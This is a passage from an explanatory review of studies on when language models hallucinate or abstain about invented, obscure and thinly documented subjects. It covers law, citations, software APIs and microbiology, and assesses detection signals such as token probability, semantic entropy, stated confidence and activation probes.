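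Extra training in a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, had a hallucination rate of 47 per cent on invented medical terms, compared with 90 per cent for the general model. The medical version of Mistral 7B did worse than the general one (76 per cent against 67), and so did the legal version on invented legal terms (90 against 64).

### Do models treat rare subjects like invented ones?

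Jung and Gonen also present evidence against the claim that models abstain on invented subjects but guess on obscure ones. They asked eight models the same kinds of question about rare real concepts, which appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. With four kinds of question and separate sets of terms and entities, this gave 64 pairs of abstention rates to compare. Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those on rare concepts, but at only 0.322 with those on common ones. They conclude that invented concepts can serve as a proxy for rare ones.

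If models responded to a rare name exactly as they do to an invented one, the claimed contrast would be wrong. The correlation does not establish this. If xᵢ is the abstention rate on invented concepts in setting i, and yᵢ the rate on rare ones, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Each rate enters the formula only as a difference from its own average, so the correlation carries no information about how high the averages are.

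Suppose that three models abstain on 90, 70 and 50 per cent of invented names, and on 50, 30 and 10 per cent of rare ones. The correlation between the two sets of rates is 1, yet every model abstains 40 points less often on rare names, as the common account predicts. The correlation would also be 1 if the rates on rare names were 90, 70 and 50. Readers need the abstention rates to tell these cases apart, and Jung and Gonen do not report them for rare concepts. They give only the sample size, 1,000 rare terms and 1,193 rare entities.

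The 64 settings are not independent either, since they come from only eight models. A cautious model will abstain more on both invented and rare concepts whatever the question, which raises the correlation. If abstention rates on common concepts varied less between settings, that alone could have lowered the second correlation.

The wording of abstentions is better evidence that models respond to rare and invented names in similar ways. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance, suggesting a different name and asking for context. In most of the models, the mix of types was similar for rare and invented concepts. When the models abstained on common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but replied that it had no particular date or place. This comparison excludes responses in which a model guessed.

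The study also leaves out the subjects that matter most to the common account, familiar names with missing details. A name that appears 15 times or fewer in trillions of tokens may never become familiar, and models should then respond to it much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did to Josh Batson's. That would be consistent with the common account. Models should be more likely to guess about names with somewhat more coverage, but Jung and Gonen excluded every concept that appeared between 16 and 499 times.

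A model that abstains equally often on invented and obscure subjects could still have a higher error rate on the invented ones, because some of its guesses about real subjects may be right. If it answers 30 per cent of the questions about each, its error rate on invented subjects is 30 per cent, since every answer about them is false. If half of its answers about obscure subjects are right, its error rate on those is 15 per cent.

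### The same models on real and invented subjects

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured absolute levels, which a correlation does not show, for 13 models released in 2024. For the real subjects, a language model wrote 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia articles rated as good quality. The articles came in equal numbers from ten bands of prominence, which the researchers estimated from the links between Wikipedia pages. One question asked who played the flute on "Living in the Material World".

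They made two sets of invented names. For the first, they mixed parts of real names to name 8,000 non-existent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. For the second, language models made up 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as Storyhouse, a bookshop in Hong Kong, and the researchers used a web search to confirm that none existed. They then asked each model to describe these things and counted how often it treated them as real.

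The table shows six of the 13 models. The share of wrong answers to real questions is calculated from the published rates and includes answers that the judge could not verify.

| Model | Real questions: abstained | Real questions: right | Real questions: wrong | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 9% | 8% | 20% | 7% |
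| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 11% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 18% | 66% | 48% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 17% | 75% | 95% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 18% | 19% | 69% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 66% | 19% |

Eleven of the 13 models show the claimed contrast with the invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o, for example, gave a wrong answer to 43 per cent of the real questions but accepted only 19 per cent of these invented names. The two exceptions, both Mistral models, accepted more than three-quarters of the names.

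With the invented species and medicines, the contrast disappears or reverses for most models. Nine of the 13 accepted these names more often than they gave wrong answers to real questions, two did both about equally often, and only the two Qwen models fit the common account. Claude 3 Haiku abstained on most of the real questions yet accepted 69 per cent of the invented species and medicines. Some of these replies were cautious. One Claude model described the invented *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently provide.

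The questions in these comparisons were not matched. The real questions asked for one precise detail, while the prompts about invented things asked for a general description, which is easier to improvise. Many of the real questions were also not about obscure subjects. The Llama and Claude models abstained more on the least prominent articles, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet were wrong more often when they answered. Obscurity can therefore increase both abstention and errors in the same model.

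Models can also abstain for reasons unrelated to the name. The Gemma models refused to give any information about medicines, real or invented, and the test counted their refusals on the invented ones as successes.

Llama 3.1 8B's low hallucination rate in PhantomBench is weak evidence that it can tell invented names from real ones, because the model also abstained on 83 per cent of questions about real Wikipedia articles. Jung and Gonen noticed in their own data that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on existing ones.

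Bang and colleagues also tested whether middling familiarity matters by setting the invented businesses and events in places that books mention rarely, moderately or often. They report that models accepted the fewest invented names for places in the middle group, but then explain why models would hallucinate most there. This explanation contradicts the result, so the experiment can't be used as evidence that guessing peaks at middling coverage.

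### A test of newer models

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models in August 2026, including Claude 5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.4-mini and several older ones. They asked 750 questions about invented entities and 750 about obscure but real facts, which they call hyper-niche. A person reviewed every obscure fact, according to the benchmark's documentation, *Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ)* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026). The other 1,500 questions were about events after the models' training data ended and documents with the answer removed. The models had no web search, and the researchers rejected any response for which the provider reported hidden reasoning.

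A program labelled each response as an abstention, a hedge (an answer marked as uncertain), a plain right answer or a plain wrong answer. Let R be the share of responses that abstain or hedge, K the share of plain right answers and W the share of plain wrong ones. C measures how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives a plain answer, with 1 as a perfect match. The overall score is

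0.30R + 0.45(1 − W) + 0.25C,

and since 1 − W = R + K, this equals 0.75R + 0.45K + 0.25C.

Across the 14 models, scores on fabricated entities and obscure facts had a correlation of 0.91, so models that handled one well generally handled the other well. But the correlation doesn't measure how high the scores were. The average score on obscure facts was 0.395, the lowest of the four categories.

We can work out some limits from that average. The models gave plain right answers to 23.6 per cent of the obscure questions, which contributed 0.45 × 0.236 = 0.106 to the score. The other two terms, 0.75R + 0.25C, therefore came to 0.289. Even if C were zero, R could be no higher than 39 per cent. So the models gave plain wrong answers, by the program's labels, to at least 38 per cent of the obscure questions.

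For fabricated entities, no answer can be right, so K is zero, and 0.75R + 0.25C must have been above 0.395. Either the models abstained and hedged more on fabricated entities than on obscure facts, or their confidence matched their accuracy much better on fabricated entities. The second explanation is less likely, because every plain answer about a fabricated entity is wrong and any confidence in it is misplaced, whereas some confident answers about obscure facts are right. The average therefore suggests the claimed contrast, although this is an inference from summary scores.

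Models differed widely on fabricated entities. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.932, which means it abstained or hedged on at least 91 per cent of them. The lowest-scoring model, at 0.106, did so on at most 14 per cent. Like Gemma 3 12B, it guessed about most invented subjects, so the claimed contrast between invented and obscure subjects hardly applies to it.

These levels are approximate because the program mislabelled some responses. Two people independently labelled 560 of the responses, and the share of abstentions and hedges was about 14 percentage points higher in their agreed labels than in the program's. The program's errors also favoured the Claude models over other families, but Claude models still took the top four places with the human labels.

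Şenol and colleagues also had no comparable set of easy questions about well-known entities, so they couldn't tell good judgement from general reluctance to answer. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, abstained or hedged on 86 per cent of all the questions, but this may partly reflect such reluctance, since it also abstained on 64 per cent of the ordinary Wikipedia questions in HalluLens.

### When the contrast appears

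How an invented name is formed affects whether a model abstains on it. PhantomBench contains one set of medical names that includes blended words, such as Airsicol and Convulorrhea, and another of recombined disease names, such as hemophilia lymphoma. When asked what the names meant, the six main models treated an average of 22 per cent of the first set and 47 per cent of the second as real, and all six did so more often for the second set. In HalluLens, models gave many more false descriptions of invented species, whose names also reuse parts of real ones, than of invented shops and events. The two HalluLens sets cover different subjects, so the form of the name may not be the only cause.

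Models are therefore likely to abstain more often on invented names that look strange than on ones that look real. Quellmarsh resembles the names of real English villages, which makes it a harder case than Airsicol. A researcher who tested only strange names would see a model abstain reliably, and might conclude too quickly that it guesses only about real subjects.

Wording can create a false contrast in a similar way. If a researcher asks whether Quellmarsh exists but asks when the real village was founded, most models will appear to abstain on the invented place and guess about the real one. Asking for the founding year of both would remove the difference in wording. The model matters too, since one that answers nearly every question, or almost none, can show little contrast whatever the names and questions.

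The contrast can also disappear when a model treats a plausible invented name as familiar or a very rare real one as unfamiliar. None of these three studies measured recognition for each name. To test this directly, researchers could sort thinly documented entities by the strength of the model's recognition signal, ask for a fact about each that the model has not learned, and check whether it guesses more often about the entities it recognises more strongly.

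Web search may make the contrast more common in everyday use. Jung and Gonen observed that commercial chatbots with search often abstained correctly on invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing. They warn that a rare real term may return a few results and still lead to a hallucination. For the real village, one result might be the gazetteer entry, which does not give the founding year.

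## Errors in law, citations, software and microbiology

Court cases, academic references, software functions and bacterial species all have official names and written records, so researchers can check a model's answers about them item by item. They also range from famous to almost undocumented. A model may invent an item, such as a lawsuit nobody brought, or name a real one but get a detail wrong, such as the judge. Searching for the name exposes an invented item but not a wrong detail, as with Quellmarsh and the real village.

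### Court cases

In 2023 a Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions over a brief that cited fictional cases from ChatGPT. ChatGPT also produced a fictional dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, a landmark gay rights case. A search would have exposed the lawyer's cases, but a search for *Obergefell* or Ginsburg would find a real case and a real justice.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured how common such errors were in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts, where most federal litigation begins. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. These are all 2023 models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. PhantomBench later tested models on legal names, but it used invented terms rather than real cases.

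The hallucination rate was the share of responses that differed from the recorded answer, and abstentions did not count as hallucinations. It ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. On average across the questions with recorded answers, all four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases.

Part of this gradient comes from the questions. When asked which court decided a case, GPT-4 was always right about the Supreme Court, but it was wrong about 49 per cent of appeals cases and 83 per cent of district cases. The prompt included each case's citation, which reveals the level of the court. That leaves one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts. If a model has accuracy a and k equally likely courts to choose from, then

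(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

measures how far it gets from pure guessing (0) towards perfection (1). GPT-4 scores about 0.47 on appeals cases and 0.16 on district cases. It therefore knew less about the lower courts even after allowing for the longer list of options.

Legal citations show how much a model's abstentions can distort its error rate. A citation such as 347 U.S. 483, for *Brown v. Board of Education*, gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page. The table shows GPT-4's results when the researchers gave it a case's name and asked for the citation, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. The share of right answers is calculated from the published error and abstention rates.

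| Court | Examples in prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | none | 28% | 62% | 10% |
| Courts of appeals | none | 2% | 73% | 25% |
| District courts | none | 0.4% | 61% | 39% |
| Supreme Court | three | 14% | 69% | 18% |
| Courts of appeals | three | 0.5% | 47% | 53% |
| District courts | three | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |

With the examples, GPT-4's error rate was lowest for the district courts because it mostly abstained on them, although it could recall almost none of their citations. Without the examples, its error rate was highest for the middle level of courts. Both patterns fit the common account that a model guesses more readily when it has partial knowledge of a name. With the examples, GPT-3.5 hardly ever abstained, and its error rate rose from 64 per cent for the Supreme Court to 94 per cent for the district courts.

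Including examples in a prompt can also make a model invent answers where it would otherwise abstain. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a verbatim quotation from a Supreme Court opinion, it abstained in 69 per cent of cases and gave a false quotation in 31 per cent. With three sample quotations in the prompt, it abstained in 15 per cent and gave a false quotation in 85 per cent. It almost never produced a genuine quotation with either prompt.

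GPT-4 was much better at judging whether a case existed. It accepted 0 to 7 per cent of invented cases, depending on the court, and 76 to 83 per cent of real ones. GPT-3.5 accepted 66 to 97 per cent of the invented cases. Dahl and colleagues attribute GPT-4's success on the invented cases to a preference for denying that any case exists, but that preference alone doesn't explain why it accepted about four-fifths of the real ones. The invented names may have been easy to spot, since one was *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. Even so, GPT-4 seems to have recognised many cases that it could not cite correctly.

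GPT-4 often accepted fabricated premises even though it could recognise real cases. When researchers asked what a real justice had argued in a dissent that the justice never wrote, it accepted the premise in 69 per cent of Supreme Court cases. Llama 2 almost never accepted it, but often because it denied that the real case or justice existed.

Dahl and colleagues compared Supreme Court cases by prominence, which they measured with PageRank, a score that is high for cases cited by many other important cases. Errors became less common as prominence rose. In every model except Llama 2, they fell sharply above the 90th percentile, so a model could still perform poorly on a case more prominent than most Supreme Court decisions.

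### Academic references

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. They ranked the disorders by public familiarity and by the number of publications and clinical trials, with major depressive disorder highest, binge eating disorder second, and body dysmorphic disorder lowest. For each disorder, they requested a general review and one on digital treatments, both with at least 20 references.

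They then looked for all 176 references in Google Scholar and other databases. A reference counted as real if its title and authors closely matched an existing publication, even if other details were wrong. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts. (For body dysmorphic disorder, the abstract gives twice as many accurate references as the detailed results, which the table follows.)

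| Disorder | References | Invented | Real, with errors | Fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% | 28% | 43% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |

The share of fully accurate references was only half as high in the reviews of body dysmorphic disorder as in those of binge eating disorder, but someone who only searched for titles would conclude that they were equally reliable. Across all six reviews, 99 references were wrong in some way, and a title search would catch only the 35 that were invented.

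That proportion varies by model. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested references in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Invented publications made up 27 per cent of the references from a GPT model and 50 per cent of those from xAI's Grok. Among faulty references alone, the shares were 39 per cent for the GPT model and 68 per cent for Grok.

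A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. Many journals give each article a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to its web page. GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of its invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

Among the real references, GPT-4o got the journal wrong in 15 per cent, the volume and page numbers in 30 per cent each, and the DOI in 38 per cent. A model can often infer a likely journal from an article's subject, but it has to have learned the page numbers and DOI for that particular article. Errors in titles and authors were also uncommon, at about 15 per cent, partly because of how a real reference was defined.

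The request for 20 references may have caused some of the inventions. According to Linardon and colleagues, more than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o gave 24 references in its review for binge eating disorder and invented 11 of them. In the review for body dysmorphic disorder, it gave only 17 and invented 4, so a smaller literature did not always lead to more inventions. The study had only one review per topic and prompt. References in the same review can share causes of error, so the reported significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the differences.

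In an earlier study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 42 mostly broad topics. Linardon and colleagues report that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references in that study were invented, compared with 18 per cent of GPT-4's. GPT-4o's overall rate in 2025 was 20 per cent, but it was tested on more specialised topics, so the similar rate does not mean that progress stopped.

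### Rarely used functions and invented packages

Programmers use cloud services through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of functions that programs call for tasks such as deleting a stored file. Each function has a fixed name and accepts specific pieces of information, called arguments, some of which are required. A program that uses the wrong name or arguments will usually fail.

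Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested models on 622 short Python tasks using functions from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each prompt contained the beginning of a program and a comment describing the next step, and the model had to write the function call. The researchers measured each function's coverage by counting how often it appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. They classed functions that appeared at most 10 times as rare and those that appeared more than 100 times as common.

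A call counted as valid if its name and arguments fitted the real function's specification. This test is lenient, because a call that fits can still contain the wrong values. GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 94 per cent of common functions, 79 per cent of the middle group and 39 per cent of rare ones. Larger models gained most in the middle group. Between the smallest and largest versions of DeepSeekCoder, the share of valid calls rose from 79 to 90 per cent for common functions, from 23 to 70 per cent for the middle group and from 5 to 35 per cent for rare ones. By contrast, size hardly helped with obscure entities in the PopQA questions described earlier.

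Models called functions that don't exist, chose the wrong existing function, or used the right one incorrectly. For example, the delete_blobs function in Microsoft's storage service requires a list of the files to delete. A model might name the function correctly but leave out the list. The call would fail, even though a search for delete_blobs would show that the function exists.

In one experiment, researchers added parts of the correct function's documentation to the prompt for StarCoder2-3B, a small programming model. Without this help, 42 per cent of the model's calls were valid. Adding the function's name raised this to 53 per cent, and adding the name with its required and optional arguments raised it to 87 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the arguments, so the model seems to have lacked those more often than the name.

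Jain and colleagues also tried a remedy that retrieves documentation only when the model names a function missing from an index of real functions. This catches invented names but misses real functions called with the wrong arguments.

Programs also depend on packages, bundles of reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry. When a model invents a package name, installation normally fails and exposes the mistake. But many registries let anyone register an unused name, so an attacker could publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. A search would then find a package that did not exist when the model first suggested it.

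### Real and invented bacteria

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested models on invented and real bacteria. The 200 invented names ranged from pairs of English words, such as Amber Field, to a real genus with an invented species, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*. The researchers asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, to rate their knowledge of each name as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the species was not real or the model had no information.

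Any rating other than "NA" counted as a hallucination, even if the model supplied no false details. The hallucination rate was 0.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano, 2.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 92 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. Many of these ratings claimed only modest knowledge. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, the team's online explanation, reports that even the weakest models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of only about 65 per cent of the names.

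Allowing a model to abstain did not always help. Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98 per cent of the invented names when the prompt had no "NA" option. The figure was 97.5 per cent with a short prompt that offered "NA", and 74 per cent with a longer one that also defined each level of knowledge.

For the real species, Münch and colleagues measured coverage by the number of Google results. *Escherichia coli* had 118 million and *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* had four. GPT-4's ratings of its own knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.70 with these counts, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o mini's ratings. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 of the 3,884 species, while GPT-4 did so for only 111.

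The researchers then asked models about traits such as cell shape and motility. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy across the possible answers so that it can't score well by always giving the most common one. Balanced accuracy averaged 73 per cent for species on which models rated their knowledge as limited and 80 per cent for those on which they rated it as extensive. It varied much more by trait, averaging 90 per cent for whether a species forms spores but only 53 per cent for whether it forms biofilms, where guessing would give 50. A model's familiarity with a species was therefore a poor guide to whether it knew a particular trait.

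Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned *Brucella cytisi* to biosafety level 3, but the species belongs in level 1, the lowest level of laboratory precautions. Taxonomists had recently moved it into *Brucella*, a genus that includes dangerous pathogens, and Münch and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the species' association with those pathogens. If so, the error resembles knowledge overshadowing, with facts about well-known *Brucella* species displacing the one about *B. cytisi*. The same model correctly classified all eight level 3 species in the dataset, so the association was often useful.

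### Is coverage the cause?

Obscure items may also be harder, more ambiguous or more recent. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers would have to change how much the training text says about an item while keeping everything else the same, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions. None of the studies in these four fields did this, but some include partial controls.

The software study comes closest to isolating the effect of coverage. Its counts come from The Stack v2, which is StarCoder2's training data, but they are only an estimate for GPT-4o. Jain and colleagues also selected functions of varying complexity within each frequency group. Giving StarCoder2-3B the list of arguments fixed most of its failures, so the tasks were not simply too difficult for it. Recency is harder to separate from coverage, because some rare functions were new and had had little time to appear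 in public code.

In the legal study, lower-court questions had more possible answers, so comparing Supreme Court cases with each other is a fairer test than comparing them with lower-court cases. But this comparison doesn't separate prominence from age, since new cases have had less time to attract citations. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. Prominence did not always predict accuracy. The models did worst on cases from the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential court of appeals.

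Ambiguity matters especially in microbiology. Models' ratings of their own knowledge of a species often differed when its name had recently changed or had several spellings. When Münch and colleagues kept only species for which a model rated its knowledge as extensive, the best balanced accuracy on Gram staining, a standard laboratory test, rose from 70 to 98 per cent. Ambiguity may explain some of this improvement, because many of the original errors involved species that stain inconsistently. If models rarely rated their knowledge of those species as extensive, the filter would have removed hard questions as well as poorly covered ones.

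The amount written about a species also cannot explain why a model knows one fact about it and not another. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, tested five leading models on 21,955 species from the Red List, an international register of extinction risk. The models got 94.9 per cent of taxonomic classifications right but only 27.2 per cent of conservation statuses. Uryu interprets this as a gap between knowledge and reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a species' name contains its genus, which usually indicates its family and higher groups, while a model has to learn each species' conservation status separately. Assessors also revise these statuses, so a model may give an outdated one.

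## Whether a model's own signals reveal a guess

Unlike court cases, most thinly documented facts have no register where someone can look them up. Someone who asks a model when the village was founded may have little besides the model itself to judge the answer by. Researchers have tried to detect guesses using four signals: the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement between repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, and its internal activations.

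### Token probability

The simplest signal is the probability that a model gives to its own answer. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, this is the product of T probabilities, so long answers score lower than short ones. To correct for length, researchers often average the logarithms,

(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | question and earlier tokens).

Others use only the probability of the answer's first token, or the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. A low value can indicate a guess, as when a model gives 1768 a probability of 4 per cent. But the first token can mislead when the answer is a date. If a model writes the year as "17" followed by "68", it may give the century a probability near 1 and have no information about the remaining digits.

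An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers were poorly calibrated. A model may also divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "1742", "in 1742" and "The village dates from 1742", so that each looks uncertain although the year is the same.

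Token probability measures how predictable an answer is to the model, not whether it is true. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) lists failures of a related signal, entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on few tokens. Invented statements can have low entropy. So can "I don't know" in a model that has learned to abstain, which makes abstentions look like confident right answers. This can distort an automatic score, though it matters little to a reader, who can see that the model has abstained. On questions about citations, entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The paper also warns that a cut-off chosen on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions will not suit a subject with a different mix.

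### Agreement between repeated samples

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, presented it as a detector for questions to which nobody has an answer key. The method puts the same question to a model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers into clusters c with the same meaning. In its simplest form, the score is

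SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Three sets of ten answers about the village show the range:

- All ten give 1742. The only cluster has a share of 1, and SE = −1 × log 1 = 0.
- Eight give 1742 and two give 1768. SE = −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50.
- All ten give different years. SE = −10 × 0.1 log 0.1 = log 10 = 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

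The years themselves don't enter the formula. If all ten answers gave 1698, the score would still be 0. Suppose the model gives the market town's date, 1698, with a probability of 95 per cent because the town is better documented than the village. All ten answers will then be 1698 about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the error will score as perfectly certain. A model that gives the right year only 8 times in 10 will look less reliable. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only measures more exactly how strongly the model favours the wrong year.

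Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only a subset of hallucinations, which they call confabulations and define as "arbitrary and incorrect" answers. This subset includes a wrong year that changes from one sample to the next, but not a wrong association that the model repeats across samples.

Comparing the meanings of a model's sampled answers sometimes catches few hallucinations, because the model can repeat the same wrong answer. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions and tasks, mostly with ten samples per question. Of the questions that drew hallucinations, the share whose samples were all grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39 per cent on ambiguous trivia to 99 per cent on synthetic financial texts. For GPT-5.4, the standard version of semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary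 in meaning, had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

Some of this failure probably comes from the clustering. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Two texts that differ in a single figure can have very similar embeddings. When they used the similarity scores without forming clusters, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the financial texts rose from 0.49 to 0.75. Clustering had evidently hidden some real disagreement, and it could hide the difference between 1742 and 1768 in the same way.

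Token probabilities can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the sampled answers agree and so form a single cluster. In these cases, the typical wrong answer had more token uncertainty than the typical right one on six of the seven datasets. But 21 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had less uncertainty than the median right answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a useless signal. The datasets had at most 200 questions each, and no method was clearly the best on any of them.

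A model also repeats its errors when they are common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model usually repeated itself in both cases. The AUROC was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

### Stated confidence

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) defines two measures of this confidence. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer of its own being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that it can answer the question at all. P(IK) usually comes from a small classifier on top of the model, and the researchers compare it with the share of sampled answers that are correct. If six out of ten sampled answers are correct,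 P(IK) should be 0.6.

They measured both calibration and AUROC, because a signal can do well on one and badly on the other. A model that gets 60 of 100 answers right and reports 60 per cent confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help to find the 40 errors. If it instead reports 99 per cent for every right answer and 95 per cent for every wrong one, it is badly overconfident, but a cut-off of 97 per cent completely separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

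Asking a model directly whether it can answer a query can reveal almost nothing. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B whether it could answer a range of queries accurately, and it nearly always said yes. Adding worked examples to the prompt hardly helped.

Asking a model to check a finished statement works better, particularly if the model first writes out what it can recall. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo make 26,803 true sentences false by changing a keyword, such as a musician's origin from Scotland to Ireland. They then asked the model whether each sentence contained misinformation. It detected 22 per cent of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Llama 3.1 70B detected 52 and 69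 per cent, respectively.

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo also flagged about 11 per cent of the true sentences, as calculated from the published results. In a text with 900 true sentences and 100 false ones, it would flag 58 false sentences and about 100 true ones, so most of the sentences it flagged would be true.

Self-checking also works worst on obscure subjects, where readers most need it. Kadotani and colleagues sorted the sentences into 20 groups by the Wikipedia page views of the entities in them, and detection improved with page views (rank correlation 0.57). The model had also written these errors on instruction. When the researchers hid the altered word and had the model fill the gap, it produced the same false word only 3 per cent of the time, so most of the errors were unlike the ones it would make unprompted. Unprompted errors are probably harder to catch, because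 a model that lacks the village's founding year has nothing to check 1768 against.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers collect a model's answers, label them right or wrong, and fit a formula such as

P(wrong) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one token and layer, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change. Because a probe reads activations and not the finished text, it can pick up signs of a guess that never reach the wording.

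Ji and colleagues trained a slightly larger probe on Llama 2's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Across 15 kinds of task, it predicted hallucinations with an average accuracy of 84 per cent. But they assigned training labels only to responses on which three automatic scores agreed, which favours clear successes and clear failures. The accuracy is therefore a weaker guide to how well the probe handles the mixed responses that partial knowledge produces.

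A probe also learns the features of its training task. Ji and colleagues' probe was still 79 per cent accurate on a separate question-answering dataset. Accuracy was 65 per cent when they trained it on questions and tested it on translations, and 38 per cent when they did the reverse. They note that Kadavath and colleagues had also found weak transfer between tasks.

*The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58. Probes of a model's activations can therefore distinguish many confident errors from right answers. This advantage shrinks for associated hallucinations, on which the best detector Cheang and colleagues trained reached only 0.69.

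### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared all four kinds of signal on errors that a model repeats. They took each model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen 2.5 models and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the eight combinations of model and dataset.

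| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, and no right answer can score lower. The definition of a self-consistent error doesn't explain the other rows, where token probability was often close to useless on repeated errors and even the probes did worse on them.

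On SciQ, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the Qwen models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and the Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total as models grew.

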